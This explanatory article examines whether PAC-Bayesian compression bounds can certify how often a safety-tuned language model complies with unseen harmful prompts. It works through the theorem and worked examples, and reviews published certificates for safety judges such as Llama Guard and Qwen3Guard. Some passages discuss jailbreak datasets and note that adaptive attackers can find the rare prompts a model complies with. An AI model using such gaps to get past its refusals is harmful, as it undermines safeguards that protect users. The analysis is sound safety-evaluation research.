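# Can PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds certify that a safety-tuned language model's refusals hold on unseen harmful prompts?

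## What is a PAC-Bayes bound, and what would it mean to certify refusals?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new data. It is calculated mainly from the model's error rate on the available data and a measure of how far training moved the model from a starting point fixed in advance. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to Bayesian statistics, the source of the terms *prior* and *posterior*, but the bound does not depend on any belief about which models are likely to be good.

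Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they can count refusals on the prompts they have collected, but they also want to know how the model will respond to prompts they have not seen. A PAC-Bayes bound would turn the count into a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the model complies with at most 1% of harmful prompts drawn from this source". In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) computed such bounds for safety judges, which are models that label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Nobody seems to have published one for a chat model's own refusals. The theorem carries over with a change of loss function, but it is harder to establish whether the resulting bound would be small and whether it would cover the prompts that matter.

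### How a model learns to refuse

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not, so developers fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with written refusals and adjust the model's weights until such refusals become likely. In preference training, people or a judge compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the weights to favour the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a judge or a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

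All of these methods adjust the weights on a finite list of prompts. How the network responds to other prompts depends on how it extends the pattern, which the training results alone do not settle. Suppose two fine-tuned models both refuse all of 10,000 training prompts. One may have learned something close to the intended rule, while the other may react to surface features, such as the names of explosives, and comply when a user asks in another language or wraps the request in a story. Neural networks are flexible enough for either outcome. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that, among the weight settings that fit a network's training data, some get new data right and others get it wrong.

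Luck is another problem. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares training to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident and be picked. Training likewise picks one setting of the weights out of an enormous number because it did well on the sample, so its score on that sample is partly due to luck. A generalisation bound quantifies how large that part can be.

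### The quantities involved

A model *h* is one complete set of weights. Its loss on a harmful prompt is 1 if it complies and 0 if it refuses. The empirical non-refusal rate, *r(h)*, is the average loss over a sample of *n* prompts, which is the fraction of them the model complied with. The true non-refusal rate, *R(h)*, is the probability that the model complies with a fresh harmful prompt from the same distribution. Statisticians call these the empirical risk and the true risk. We want to know *R(h)*, but we can only measure *r(h)*. If the model samples its responses at random, each draw includes the response as well as the prompt. Somebody also has to decide what counts as compliance, and the mathematics assumes those labels are correct. A program that refuses every request has a true non-refusal rate of zero, so an upper bound on this rate means little without a separate measure of usefulness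 on harmless requests.

The prompts must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and no draw influences another. This condition concerns only how the prompts are drawn. As Lotfi and colleagues note, one can draw independent samples from a set whose members all resemble each other.

If the developer fixes the model before drawing the sample, the empirical rate is an unbiased estimate of the true one, and Hoeffding's inequality gives *R(h)* ≤ *r(h)* + √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) with probability at least 1−δ. If the developer uses the sample to choose among *M* models, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(*M*/δ), which loosens the bound to account for the choice. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 data points. The best classifier errs on 26% of the points, and the upper bound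 on its true error rate is 32.2% at 95% confidence. With a single classifier from the start, the bound would have been about 29.9%.

Fine-tuning chooses among far more than 100 models. The weights have so many possible settings that ln *M* is enormous, or infinite if we treat the weights as real numbers. PAC-Bayes theory replaces ln *M* with a quantity that depends on which model is chosen.

### The theorem

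The form that matters most for refusals is the Seeger–Langford bound, which Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, state for any loss between 0 and 1. Fix a prior *P*. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior *Q* satisfies

kl( *r(Q)* ‖ *R(Q)* ) ≤ [ KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln( (2 + √(2*n*)) / δ ) ] / *n*

where:

- *P*, the prior, is a probability distribution over possible models, fixed before anyone sees the sample.
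- *Q*, the posterior, is a distribution over models that may depend on the sample in any way at all. It can put all its weight on one model.
- *r(Q)* and *R(Q)* are the empirical and true non-refusal rates, averaged over models drawn from *Q*. For a single model they are simply *r(h)* and *R(h)*.
- KL(*Q*‖*P*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under *Q* of ln(*Q(h)*/*P(h)*). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as *Q* favours models to which *P* gave little weight. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.
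- kl(*q*‖*p*), in small letters, is the same divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *q* and *p*: *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1−*q*) ln((1−*q*)/(1−*p*)).
- δ is the permitted chance that the sample misleads. The confidence level is 1−δ, and 95% confidence means δ = 0.05.

The certificate's upper limit is the largest true rate *p*, at or above the empirical rate, that still satisfies the inequality. We find it numerically after computing the right-hand side. The certificate consists of this limit, its confidence level, and the certified distribution. The certified distribution is the distribution of prompts from which the sample came, including the system prompt and decoding settings.

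A chat service normally runs one set of weights, so the natural posterior puts all its probability on one model. Lamb and colleagues make this choice for their judges. The KL divergence then reduces to ln(1/*P(h)*), where *P(h)* is the prior probability of the chosen model. If that probability is one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. This works only if the set of possible models is discrete, because a smooth prior over real-valued weights gives any single point a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

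Some invented inputs show how the terms trade off. Take 10,000 harmful prompts and 95% confidence:

| KL divergence (nats) | Limit if the model complied with none of the sample | Limit if it complied with 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 67.1% |

The confidence term contributes about 8 nats, and raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% would add only about 4 more. The bound depends mostly on the KL divergence relative to the number of prompts, *n*. Once the divergence is several times *n*, the upper limit on the error rate is close to 100% and the bound is vacuous. Alquier gives the example of a toy image classifier with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1. With a uniform prior and 10,000 images, the upper limit from the simple square-root form of the bound is well above 1. Language models have thousands of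 times as many weights, and the way to avoid a vacuous bound is to make the change from fine-tuning describable in very few bits.

Seldin calls the prior an auxiliary construction, and the theorem does not assume that it reflects how good models are distributed in the world. A poor prior makes the bound loose but does not invalidate it. Choosing the prior after seeing the sample would invalidate it, because one could then train the model first and declare a prior that puts all its weight on the result, which would reduce the bound's penalty for departing from the prior to zero.

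Lamb and colleagues stress that the prior, and the pretrained model underneath it, must be independent of the particular sample but not of the distribution it came from. By the same reasoning, a chat model could already have learned a good deal about harmful requests before its safety fine-tuning, and the prior could be built around that earlier model without adding a penalty to the bound. But the condition would fail if the certification prompts themselves had been in the pretraining data.

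### Why the bound holds

Seldin gives the full proof, which has three steps. Here *f(h)* denotes *n* times kl(*r(h)*‖*R(h)*), a measure of how badly the sample misrepresents model *h*.

The *change of measure* step uses an inequality that holds for any function *f* and any two distributions, here the posterior *Q* and the prior *P*. The average of *f* under *Q* is at most KL(*Q*‖*P*) plus log *Z*, where *Z* is the average of e^*f* under *P*. The inequality involves no probability and is true of every sample. The posterior enters this bound only through the KL term, so showing that *Z* is small controls the other term for every posterior at once, including the one that training will produce.

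Next, we find the mean of *Z*, an exponential moment, over all the samples we might have drawn. The proof needs a prior fixed in advance here so that we can average over samples for each model separately, and only then average over models. For one fixed model, the number of compliances *k* in *n* independent prompts follows the binomial distribution. Multiplying the probability of each *k* by e^*f* cancels the true rate *R(h)* and leaves the sum over *k* of C(*n*,*k*) (*k*/*n*)^*k* (1−*k*/*n*)^(*n*−*k*), where C(*n*,*k*) counts the ways to choose *k* prompts out of *n*. The sum depends only on *n*, so it is the same for a model that complies with half of all harmful prompts as for one that complies with one in a thousand. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that it is at most 2√*n* for *n* of 8 or more. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues observe that the same analysis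 also gives a bound of 2 + √(2*n*), which is smaller from *n* = 12 onwards.

*Markov's inequality* states that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, *Z* is at most (2 + √(2*n*))/δ. Substituting this into the change of measure and dividing by *n* bounds the average divergence. Since kl is convex, the divergence between the two averaged rates is no larger than the average divergence, and the theorem follows. Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step of the argument.

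With probability 1−δ, the bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the developer may use any optimiser and training objective, compare many candidates on the sample and keep the best. The KL term loosens the bound to account only for the selection that took place. Seldin compares this to a restaurant where guests pay on leaving for the dishes they took, and compares older theories, which measure the complexity of the whole set of models, to one where guests pay a fixed sum at the door.

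### From McAllester to language models

David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s, building on an analysis of Bayesian estimators by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson. McAllester's version adds a square root to the empirical rate, so *R(Q)* is at most *r(Q)* + √(*C*/2*n*), where *C* is the KL divergence plus a confidence term. John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the square root with the binary divergence in 2001 and 2002. This tightens the bound most for models that rarely err, which is the case that matters for refusals. With 10,000 prompts, no compliances, a KL divergence of 100 nats and the same confidence term, the square-root form gives an upper limit of 7.3% and the binary form gives 1.1%. Maurer's note, whose first version dates from 2004, roughly halved the term that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

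Between 2003 and 2007, Olivier Catoni developed another bound, which has a free parameter and an explicit formula for the best posterior at each value of that parameter. The parameter had to be chosen before seeing the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved a version that holds for all parameter values at once. They showed that, at the best parameter value, it gives the Seeger–Langford limit, so the two bounds are equivalent for our purposes. Lamb and colleagues use the Rodríguez-Gálvez version to compute their certificates for judges.

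### What a certificate of refusals would cover

A valid certificate would put an upper bound on the average non-refusal rate over prompts from the certified distribution, for one set of weights under one set of conditions. Lamb and colleagues list what must stay the same between certification and use in their setting: the weights of the model whose outputs the judge evaluates, the decoding procedure, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts. Changing any of them requires a new calculation. The same list applies to a chat model's refusals, except that the weights are those of the certified model itself.

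The confidence level refers to the random draw of the sample. If a developer repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with fresh prompts, a fresh round of fine-tuning and a fresh limit at 95% confidence, at most about one limit in twenty would be false. For the one certificate the developer holds, the true rate either lies below the limit or does not. The 95% is neither the share of prompts refused nor the probability that a given prompt is safe.

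A "certified" model does not necessarily refuse every harmful prompt. The theorem cannot establish that from any finite sample, because its right-hand side is always above zero, and so is the limit. In the table above, a model that needed no training and never complied on the sample still has a limit of 0.08%. A small rate can also mean many compliances. At one million harmful prompts a month, a true rate of 1% means about 10,000 compliances, and the same few kinds of prompt may succeed every time.

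A low overall non-refusal rate also doesn't guarantee that each topic is safe. The overall rate is a weighted average, so a topic that makes up a share *w* of the certified distribution can have a non-refusal rate as high as the limit divided by *w*. Under a limit of 1%, a topic with a tenth of the prompts could fail 10% of the time, and a topic with a hundredth of them could fail every time. If the rare topic is nerve agent synthesis, the average is close to useless as a measure of safety. Topics can be certified separately, but this requires more data. Egida, one of the benchmarks that Lamb and colleagues use, has 792 certification examples across nine hazard categories. With a sample of that size, no errors and a KL divergence of zero, the overall limit is 0.8%. Splitting the sample evenly into nine parts and dividing the 5% chance of error among them raises each topic's limit to 8.6%.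 Any KL divergence from training would raise it further.

A certificate for refusals would not support the most ambitious reading, that nobody can break the model, because an attacker does not draw prompts from the certified distribution. Lamb and colleagues point out that the i.i.d. condition does not restrict what the prompts contain, and Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. A certificate for refusals could likewise cover a fixed collection of jailbreaks, on average. But someone who tries a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts the wording is looking for the prompts on which the model complies, and these could be easy to find even if they make up no more than 1% of the distribution.

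## How can a bound say anything about a model with billions of parameters?

A chat model has billions of weights, and its developer may have only ten thousand harmful prompts. If every weight added even one nat to the KL divergence, no realistic collection of prompts would be large enough to give a useful bound. Compression bounds avoid this problem by counting only what fine-tuning changed, and they are useful when that change can be stored in a very short file.

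### Why counting parameters fails

The best-known measure of complexity in the older theories is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least as large as the number of parameters, so a bound based on it is vacuous until the training examples outnumber the parameters. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give the example of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The bound is already vacuous when the first layer has 72 units, and so about 56,000 weights. By the same reasoning, a chat model with eight billion parameters would need at least eight billion harmful prompts for a non-vacuous bound.

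Other bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Dziugaite and Roy computed leading bounds of this kind for networks trained on real data and found them vacuous too.

Large networks are hard to bound because they are flexible enough to memorise their training data. In experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers, which Dziugaite and Roy take as their starting point, the usual training procedure fitted images almost perfectly even with random labels. Such a network could also memorise 10,000 refusals, and a bound that treats all weight settings alike has to allow for the settings that memorise.

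### Writing down only what changed

Lamb and colleagues certify their judges by measuring the length of the file needed to rebuild them. The same procedure would work for a chat model:

1. **Freeze the base model.** The developer fixes the pretrained weights before drawing the sample, and fine-tuning leaves them alone.
2. **Train an adaptor.** In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual method, training adds to each frozen weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, and only the thin matrices change.
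3. **Quantise the adaptor.** The developer rounds each trained number to one of a few allowed values. At 2 bits per number, these are −*s*, 0 and +*s*, where *s* is a scale factor.
4. **Compress the result losslessly.** A general-purpose compressor such as Brotli looks for regularities in the rounded numbers. If it fails to shorten the file, the developer keeps the uncompressed version and spends one bit on recording that choice.
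5. **Rebuild the model from the file and count its compliances on the sample.** Rounding may have changed some responses, so the count has to come from the rebuilt model.

The description length is the length of the file in bits. We can think of the developer as sending the file to someone who already has the base model and the software to unpack it. Lamb and colleagues use the term "decoder" for everything the recipient already has. The base model may take up many gigabytes, but it adds nothing to the description length because the developer fixed it without looking at the sample.

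The file must include anything chosen using the sample. For the judges, this means the rounded numbers, the scale factors, the random seed and the choice of settings. If the developer tried *K* configurations and kept the best, recording the choice takes log₂ *K* bits, rounded up, which is only 10 bits for a thousand configurations. A system prompt written in advance is part of the decoder and adds no bits, but one that the developer tuned on the certification sample counts towards the description length.

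The shortest adaptors contain very little information. Lamb and colleagues introduce one called LoRA-GT, which builds on the earlier TinyLoRA. LoRA-GT factorises each frozen weight matrix to find its main directions and uses a random seed to determine how to mix them. The smallest version trains one number per layer, which controls how far all the matrices in that layer move. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety judge with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, so this version trains 32 numbers. At 2 bits each, they take 64 bits, and a shared 16-bit scale factor brings the total to 80. A separate scale factor for each layer would have brought it to 576.

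The certificate covers only the rebuilt model, so it does not apply if the developer deploys the unrounded version, however similar the two seem.

### From file length to KL divergence

The prior should give shorter files a higher probability, and the probabilities must not add up to more than one. Kraft's inequality, a standard result in coding theory, provides a way to do this. For any set of binary codewords in which no codeword is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1.

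Files of arbitrary length do not have this property, since 01 is the beginning of 0110. The remedy is to put the file's length in front of it, written in a code that marks its own end. Lamb and colleagues use the Elias δ code, which takes

*e(b)* = ⌊log₂ *b*⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ *b*⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1

bits to write the number *b*, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A file of *b* bits then has a codeword of *b* + *e(b)* bits. We can define the prior as *P(h)* = 2^(−(*b* + *e(b)*))/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords. Kraft's inequality ensures that *Z* is at most 1.

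For a single deployed model, the KL divergence is ln(1/*P(h)*), so

KL = (*b* + *e(b)*) ln 2 + ln *Z* ≤ (*b* + *e(b)*) ln 2.

The inequality holds because ln *Z* is zero or negative. For an 80-bit file, *e(b)* is 11, and the divergence is at most 91 × 0.693 = 63 nats. Lamb and colleagues use a slightly different prior, based on the length of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute that length in general, but any actual file gives an upper limit on it, and the resulting formula is the same.

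The size of the base model does not appear in the formula. Short files help because at most 2^*b* different models have a file of exactly *b* bits, so when *b* is small, few such models could have done well on the sample by luck.

### A worked example

This example is a new calculation, not a published result. Suppose that a fine-tuned model refuses all 10,000 of its training prompts, that its developer drew them independently from one distribution, and that δ is 0.05. The confidence term in the Seeger–Langford bound is then 8.0 nats, and the upper limit on the non-refusal rate is 1 − e^(−(KL + 8.0)/10,000).

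The table applies this to three adaptor sizes that Lamb and colleagues report for their judges. LoRA-XS, a method of intermediate size, trains a small square matrix for each weight matrix.

| Adaptor | Description length (bits) | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Limit with 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-GT | 80 | 63 | 0.7% | 1,400 |
| LoRA-XS | 2,568 | 1,792 | 16.5% | 35,000 |
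| Ordinary LoRA | 810,384 | 561,735 | 100% | 11 million |

The 80-bit file leaves out the seed and the record of which settings the developer chose, but ten more bits would raise the bound by less than 0.1 percentage points. The ordinary LoRA adaptor is a small one, with rank 1 (the lowest possible) and 2 bits per number, for a judge with only one billion parameters. Even after Brotli removed more than 40% of its raw size, the adaptor contributes 56 nats for each of the 10,000 prompts, which makes the bound vacuous.

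The example also assumes a refusal on every training prompt. If rounding made the 80-bit model comply with 2% of them, its limit would rise from 0.7% to 4.1%. The example also assumes that 32 numbers with three possible values each are enough to make a chat model refuse, which is far from obvious.

A 1% limit is achievable in this example, but 0.1% is much harder. With 10,000 prompts, a limit of 0.1% allows 10.0 nats in total. The confidence term uses 8.0 of them, leaving 2.0 nats, or about 3 bits. That is enough to choose among seven models fixed in advance, but not to train one in any ordinary sense. An 80-bit change would need about 72,000 prompts to meet the 0.1% limit, and the model would have to refuse every one.

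A simpler bound allows slightly more bits. When the posterior is a single model, we can give each candidate a share of the permitted 5% chance of error, in proportion to its prior probability, and add up the shares. The confidence term then falls to ln(1/δ), or 3.0 nats, which leaves about 10 bits. That is enough to choose among roughly 1,100 models, but still far short of 80 bits. The SubLoRA work described below uses a square-root version of this bound.

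### From digit classifiers to language models

Dziugaite and Roy computed the first bounds for modern networks. They trained networks with millions of parameters to sort MNIST digits into two classes, using tens of thousands of images. They then looked for a broad range of weight settings around the trained network that performed nearly as well. Their posterior was a normal distribution over the weights, and they adjusted its centre and width to make the bound as small as possible. This resembles compression, although it uses no files, because a rough value for a weight is enough when small changes to it do no harm.

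Their upper bounds on the error rate ranged from 16% to 22%, whereas bounds from held-out images were around 3%. The guarantee covered a randomised network that draws fresh weights for every input, not the network produced by ordinary training. Each data point was a labelled image. The result mattered because any non-vacuous bound was surprising for networks of that size.

Later researchers tightened the bounds by learning the prior from one part of the data and computing the certificate on the rest, which keeps the prior independent of the sample used in the bound. The prompts used to build the prior then no longer count towards *n*. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, credit earlier such work with remarkably tight certificates. They compared ways of building the prior on six datasets and found that the best share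 of the data to use for it may depend on the dataset. However, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) still describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

Language models came next. Lotfi and colleagues developed SubLoRA to pretrain small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in a form that compresses well. Training started from random weights and could change them only within a low-dimensional space inside a LoRA adaptor, so the file had to record only the position in that space. The tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) depend on each other, so the researchers treated each document as one data point.

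The bounds were barely non-vacuous. For a model with 124 million parameters, trained with SubLoRA to be compressible, the upper limit on the share of next tokens predicted wrongly was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. The limit on its average loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The same architecture with ordinary pretraining predicted held-out text far better (4.35 bits per token, against 10.53 for the SubLoRA model), but its limit was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. The SubLoRA model often wrote ungrammatical text, so the non-vacuous bounds covered a model that nobody would want to deploy.

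A follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), counts tokens instead of documents as data points. Because tokens are not independent, it uses a martingale argument, which compares the loss on each token with its expected value given all the text before it. The difference is zero on average at every step, whatever came before, so the differences tend to cancel out over a long text. Azuma's inequality bounds how far their sum is likely to stray from zero.

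This greatly increased the number of data points. The Amber dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, enough to keep the bound informative even when it must account for the description of an entire language model. The researchers used public versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models that others had already rounded to 2 bits per weight, and did no special training. The limit on next-token error was 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. By a rough calculation, two bits for each of 70 billion weights come to about 97 billion nats, so with 1.2 trillion tokens the square-root form of the bound adds only about 20 percentage points to the measured error. These models write good text and people use them, but the guarantee covers the 2-bit copies, not the full-precision originals.

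### Why a bound on next-token loss does not bound refusals

None of these guarantees carries over to a chat model, mainly because the token-level bound concerns only contexts already in the data, as Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues state explicitly. It limits the expected loss if we kept those contexts and drew the next token again. A new harmful prompt is a new context, so the bound does not cover it.

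They argue that the quantity is meaningful because many different tokens can follow the same context, so a model cannot do well merely by memorising the one that did. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of the bounded quantity had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is good evidence that the bound tracks general ability, but it is not a guarantee for new prompts, and general ability is not the same as refusing. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 had looser bounds than the base versions, because tuning for dialogue made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Ranking models by next-token bound would therefore favour the base versions.

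Averaging over tokens causes a separate problem. Suppose each reference refusal is 100 tokens long and a model predicts 99 of them correctly, so its token error is 1%. If its one mistake is always the first token, where it predicts "Sure" instead of the "I" in "I can't help with that", the model may still comply with every prompt. During the test, the model sees the correct refusal up to each token, but in use it continues from its own words, so its accuracy on the rest of the refusal is irrelevant once it has written "Sure".

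One mathematical link connects the two quantities. If the model samples from its full distribution, the chance that it produces the reference refusal word for word is 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the total loss on that refusal in bits. The chance of compliance is therefore at most 1 − 2^(−*L*). But a loss of 0.1 bits per token over 100 tokens gives *L* = 10 and an upper limit of 99.9%. The limit is this loose because the calculation counts every other wording of a refusal as compliance. Applying it to new prompts would also need a bound on the loss for those prompts, which the token-level theorem does not provide.

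For refusals, then, one data point has to be one prompt together with the model's response. If the 10,000 refusals in the worked example were each 100 tokens long, counting tokens instead would give a sample of a million, and the square-root bound for the ordinary LoRA adaptor would fall from vacuous to about 53%. But that figure would describe token errors on the same 10,000 prompts, so the developer would learn nothing from it about whether the model would refuse a new prompt.

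### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Researchers have since tried to reduce the KL divergence without shrinking the model. *Certifying Deep Network Risks and Individual Predictions with PAC-Bayes Loss* (NeurIPS 2025) proposes a localised prior, which concentrates gently around the weights that standard training tends to favour. The trained weights then end up closer to the prior, and the developer does not have to set data aside to build it. The method adds the prior to the training loss, so it certifies only networks trained this way, not a chat model already fine-tuned by other means. The experiments include fine-tuning on language tasks, and at the scale of ImageNet, a large image collection, the certificates are typically within three percentage points of the test error. That is impressive for an image classifier, but for refusals a three-point gap could turn a measured failure rate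 of 0.5% into a limit of 3.5%, most of which would be slack.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the error rate of a deployed model without changing it. They train a simpler surrogate, certify it with a compression or PAC-Bayes bound, and measure how often the two models disagree on fresh data. The deployed model's error rate cannot exceed the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, and we can bound both. Each data point is one example, such as an image or a product review.

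Covering the real model makes the bound looser. On MNIST, the target model's test error was 0.5%, and the bound through a compressed surrogate was 3.45%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of images, the figures were 5.84% and 35.06%. For a GPT-2 model that classified Amazon reviews, the test loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The tightest bounds on both image sets came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, which is essentially a held-out test.

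The method's main attraction is that the fresh data need no labels, because measuring disagreement does not require knowing which model is right. This is no advantage for refusals, since the right response to every harmful prompt is to refuse. Someone still has to judge whether each response complies. Once they have judged the deployed model's responses to fresh prompts, they can compute a held-out bound directly from the number that comply, without a surrogate.

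In a use better suited to compression, Bazinet and colleagues also applied the disagreement bound to models and their own rounded copies, and found that it could guarantee a disagreement rate of about 2% or less for 4-bit copies. A developer could certify a compressed chat model, then extend the certificate to the full-precision version by adding the guaranteed disagreement to the limit. In the worked example this would raise the limit from 0.7% to about 2.7%, so deploying the compressed model would be the better choice if it is good enough to use.

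Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use formal verification instead of PAC-Bayes theory. They work out how far the trained model could change if someone replaced one training example, since a training procedure cannot overfit much if replacing any single example barely changes the result. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound ones of the same type. But they limit the gap between training and true error averaged over all the training sets one might have drawn, not the gap for the particular model that was trained. For language models, they cover only classification heads, which are small output layers trained on top of a network.

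The boldest claim comes from *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), which reports non-vacuous bounds for ordinary LoRA, using rank-16 adaptors on LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The bounds on token loss range from 0.918 for the smallest model to 0.822 for the largest, on a scale where a bound of 1 is vacuous. They apply to the average loss when random noise is added to the adaptor's weights, not to the loss of the adaptor a developer would deploy.

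Guo's figures are lower than the vacuous result for ordinary LoRA in the worked example because Guo counts tokens, rather than documents, as data points. With documents as data points, the limits in the thesis are 1.148, 1.117 and 1.071, all vacuous. The thesis also contains an example with 2,000 documents in which the complexity term is supposedly about 0.18, small enough to certify the adaptor. The formula given for this term is the square root of *r*(*d* + *k*)/*N*, up to constants and logarithms. With a rank *r* of 16, matrix dimensions *d* + *k* of 8,192 and *N* = 2,000, it comes to about 8, and unstated constants are unlikely to account for a factor of 45. Multiplying by the 64 matrices that the adaptor changes, inside the square root as in the thesis's main theorem, gives about 65.

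## How tight are the bounds obtained so far for safety models?

The only safety models with published PAC-Bayes certificates seem to be judges, which label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In experiments by Lamb and colleagues, the best upper bounds on a judge's rate of wrong labels range from about 17% with 300,000 labelled examples to nearly 40% with 800.

An earlier version, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), appears in the listings of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In May 2026, Lamb announced that it had been accepted to an ICML workshop on the foundations of generalisation rather than the main conference. The figures below come from the later, full-length paper.

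### What the judges had to do

The five judges belong to two families of guardrail models, which developers run alongside a chat model to block or escalate unsafe messages. Llama Guard 3 comes in sizes of 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. All five could already recognise harmful content, and fine-tuning adapted them to the definition of harm in each of four datasets:

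- Egida has 792 certification examples, each a jailbreak attempt with a response from one of ten open-weight chat models. Five people labelled each response, and the majority decided.
- OpenAI Moderation has 1,344 examples. They are user prompts without responses, so the judge labels only the prompt.
- Aegis 2.0 has 28,984 examples. A conversation counts as unsafe if either the prompt or the response is unsafe, so the prompt alone sometimes settles the label.
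- BeaverTails has 300,567 examples, and the judge labels only the response.

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned each judge on the whole certification sample, rounded and compressed the adaptor, and computed the bound on the same sample at 95% confidence. They used separate test examples only to measure how far the bounds lay above the error rate on new data. They repeated this for adaptors ranging from ordinary LoRA, whose files took up millions of bits, down to their own LoRA-GT.

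### How LoRA-GT shortens the file

LoRA-GT stores one scale factor for the whole model, whereas the design it improves on stores one per layer. With one per layer, the 80-bit adaptor for Llama Guard 3 8B would have needed 576 bits, 512 of them for scale factors.

File size matters most when examples are scarce. If a judge errs on 16% of Egida's 792 certification examples, the Seeger–Langford formula gives an upper limit on its error rate of about 66% for a 576-bit file, which is worse than tossing a coin, and about 35% for an 80-bit file.

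Coarse rounding can also increase error. At 2 bits per number, which allow only three values, a scale factor large enough for the biggest trained number rounds every number less than a third of its size to zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore search for a smaller scale factor, which reduces the few largest numbers but preserves more of the small ones. Across 60 adaptors, rounding to 2 bits raised the error on the certification sample by an average of 12.5 percentage points without the search and 6.5 points with it. At 4 bits, the increase was less than one point with or without the search.

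Whether 4 bits give a tighter certificate than 2 depends on the number of examples. Using 4 would add 64 bits, or 44 nats, to the smallest adaptor for Llama Guard 3 8B. That is 0.056 nats per example on Egida but only 0.00015 on BeaverTails. On average, 2 bits gave the tighter certificates on the two small datasets and 4 bits on the two large ones.

### The certificates

The table gives the results for LoRA-GT. Each cell lists the error rate on the test examples, then the certified upper limit, both as percentages.

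| Judge | Egida | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.8 / 36.7 | 15.8 / 25.8 | 17.7 / 18.6 | 16.8 / 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 20.4 / 39.5 | 20.2 / 30.5 | 28.2 / 32.2 | 21.3 / 22.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 17.3 / 36.1 | 14.9 / 29.8 | 13.9 / 22.7 | 16.5 / 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.3 / 38.2 | 13.4 / 25.9 | 17.6 / 23.5 | 18.2 / 20.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.8 / 36.0 | 14.3 / 26.5 | 15.1 / 17.8 | 16.2 / 16.9 |

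Lamb and colleagues report vacuous bounds for ordinary LoRA with every judge on every dataset. Even the shortest LoRA file they list, at 810,384 bits, adds 1.9 nats per BeaverTails example, enough to push the limit above 90%. LoRA-XS, whose files are a few thousand bits long, did nearly as well as LoRA-GT on BeaverTails, with limits from 21.3% to 24.3%, but its limits on Egida ran from 96.1% to 99.6%. The Egida limits are non-vacuous only in the technical sense that they lie below 100%, since a judge that guessed at random would be wrong half the time.

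For LoRA-GT, the gap between the limit and the test error shrinks as the sample grows. It is 19 to 24 percentage points on Egida, 10 to 15 on OpenAI Moderation, 1 to 9 on Aegis and less than 2 on BeaverTails. The gap varies within a column partly because the limit starts from the error on the certification sample, which can differ from the test error. Egida has only 196 test examples, so Llama Guard 3 8B's test error of 14.3% represents 28 mistakes, and a different set of examples could easily have moved it by a few points.

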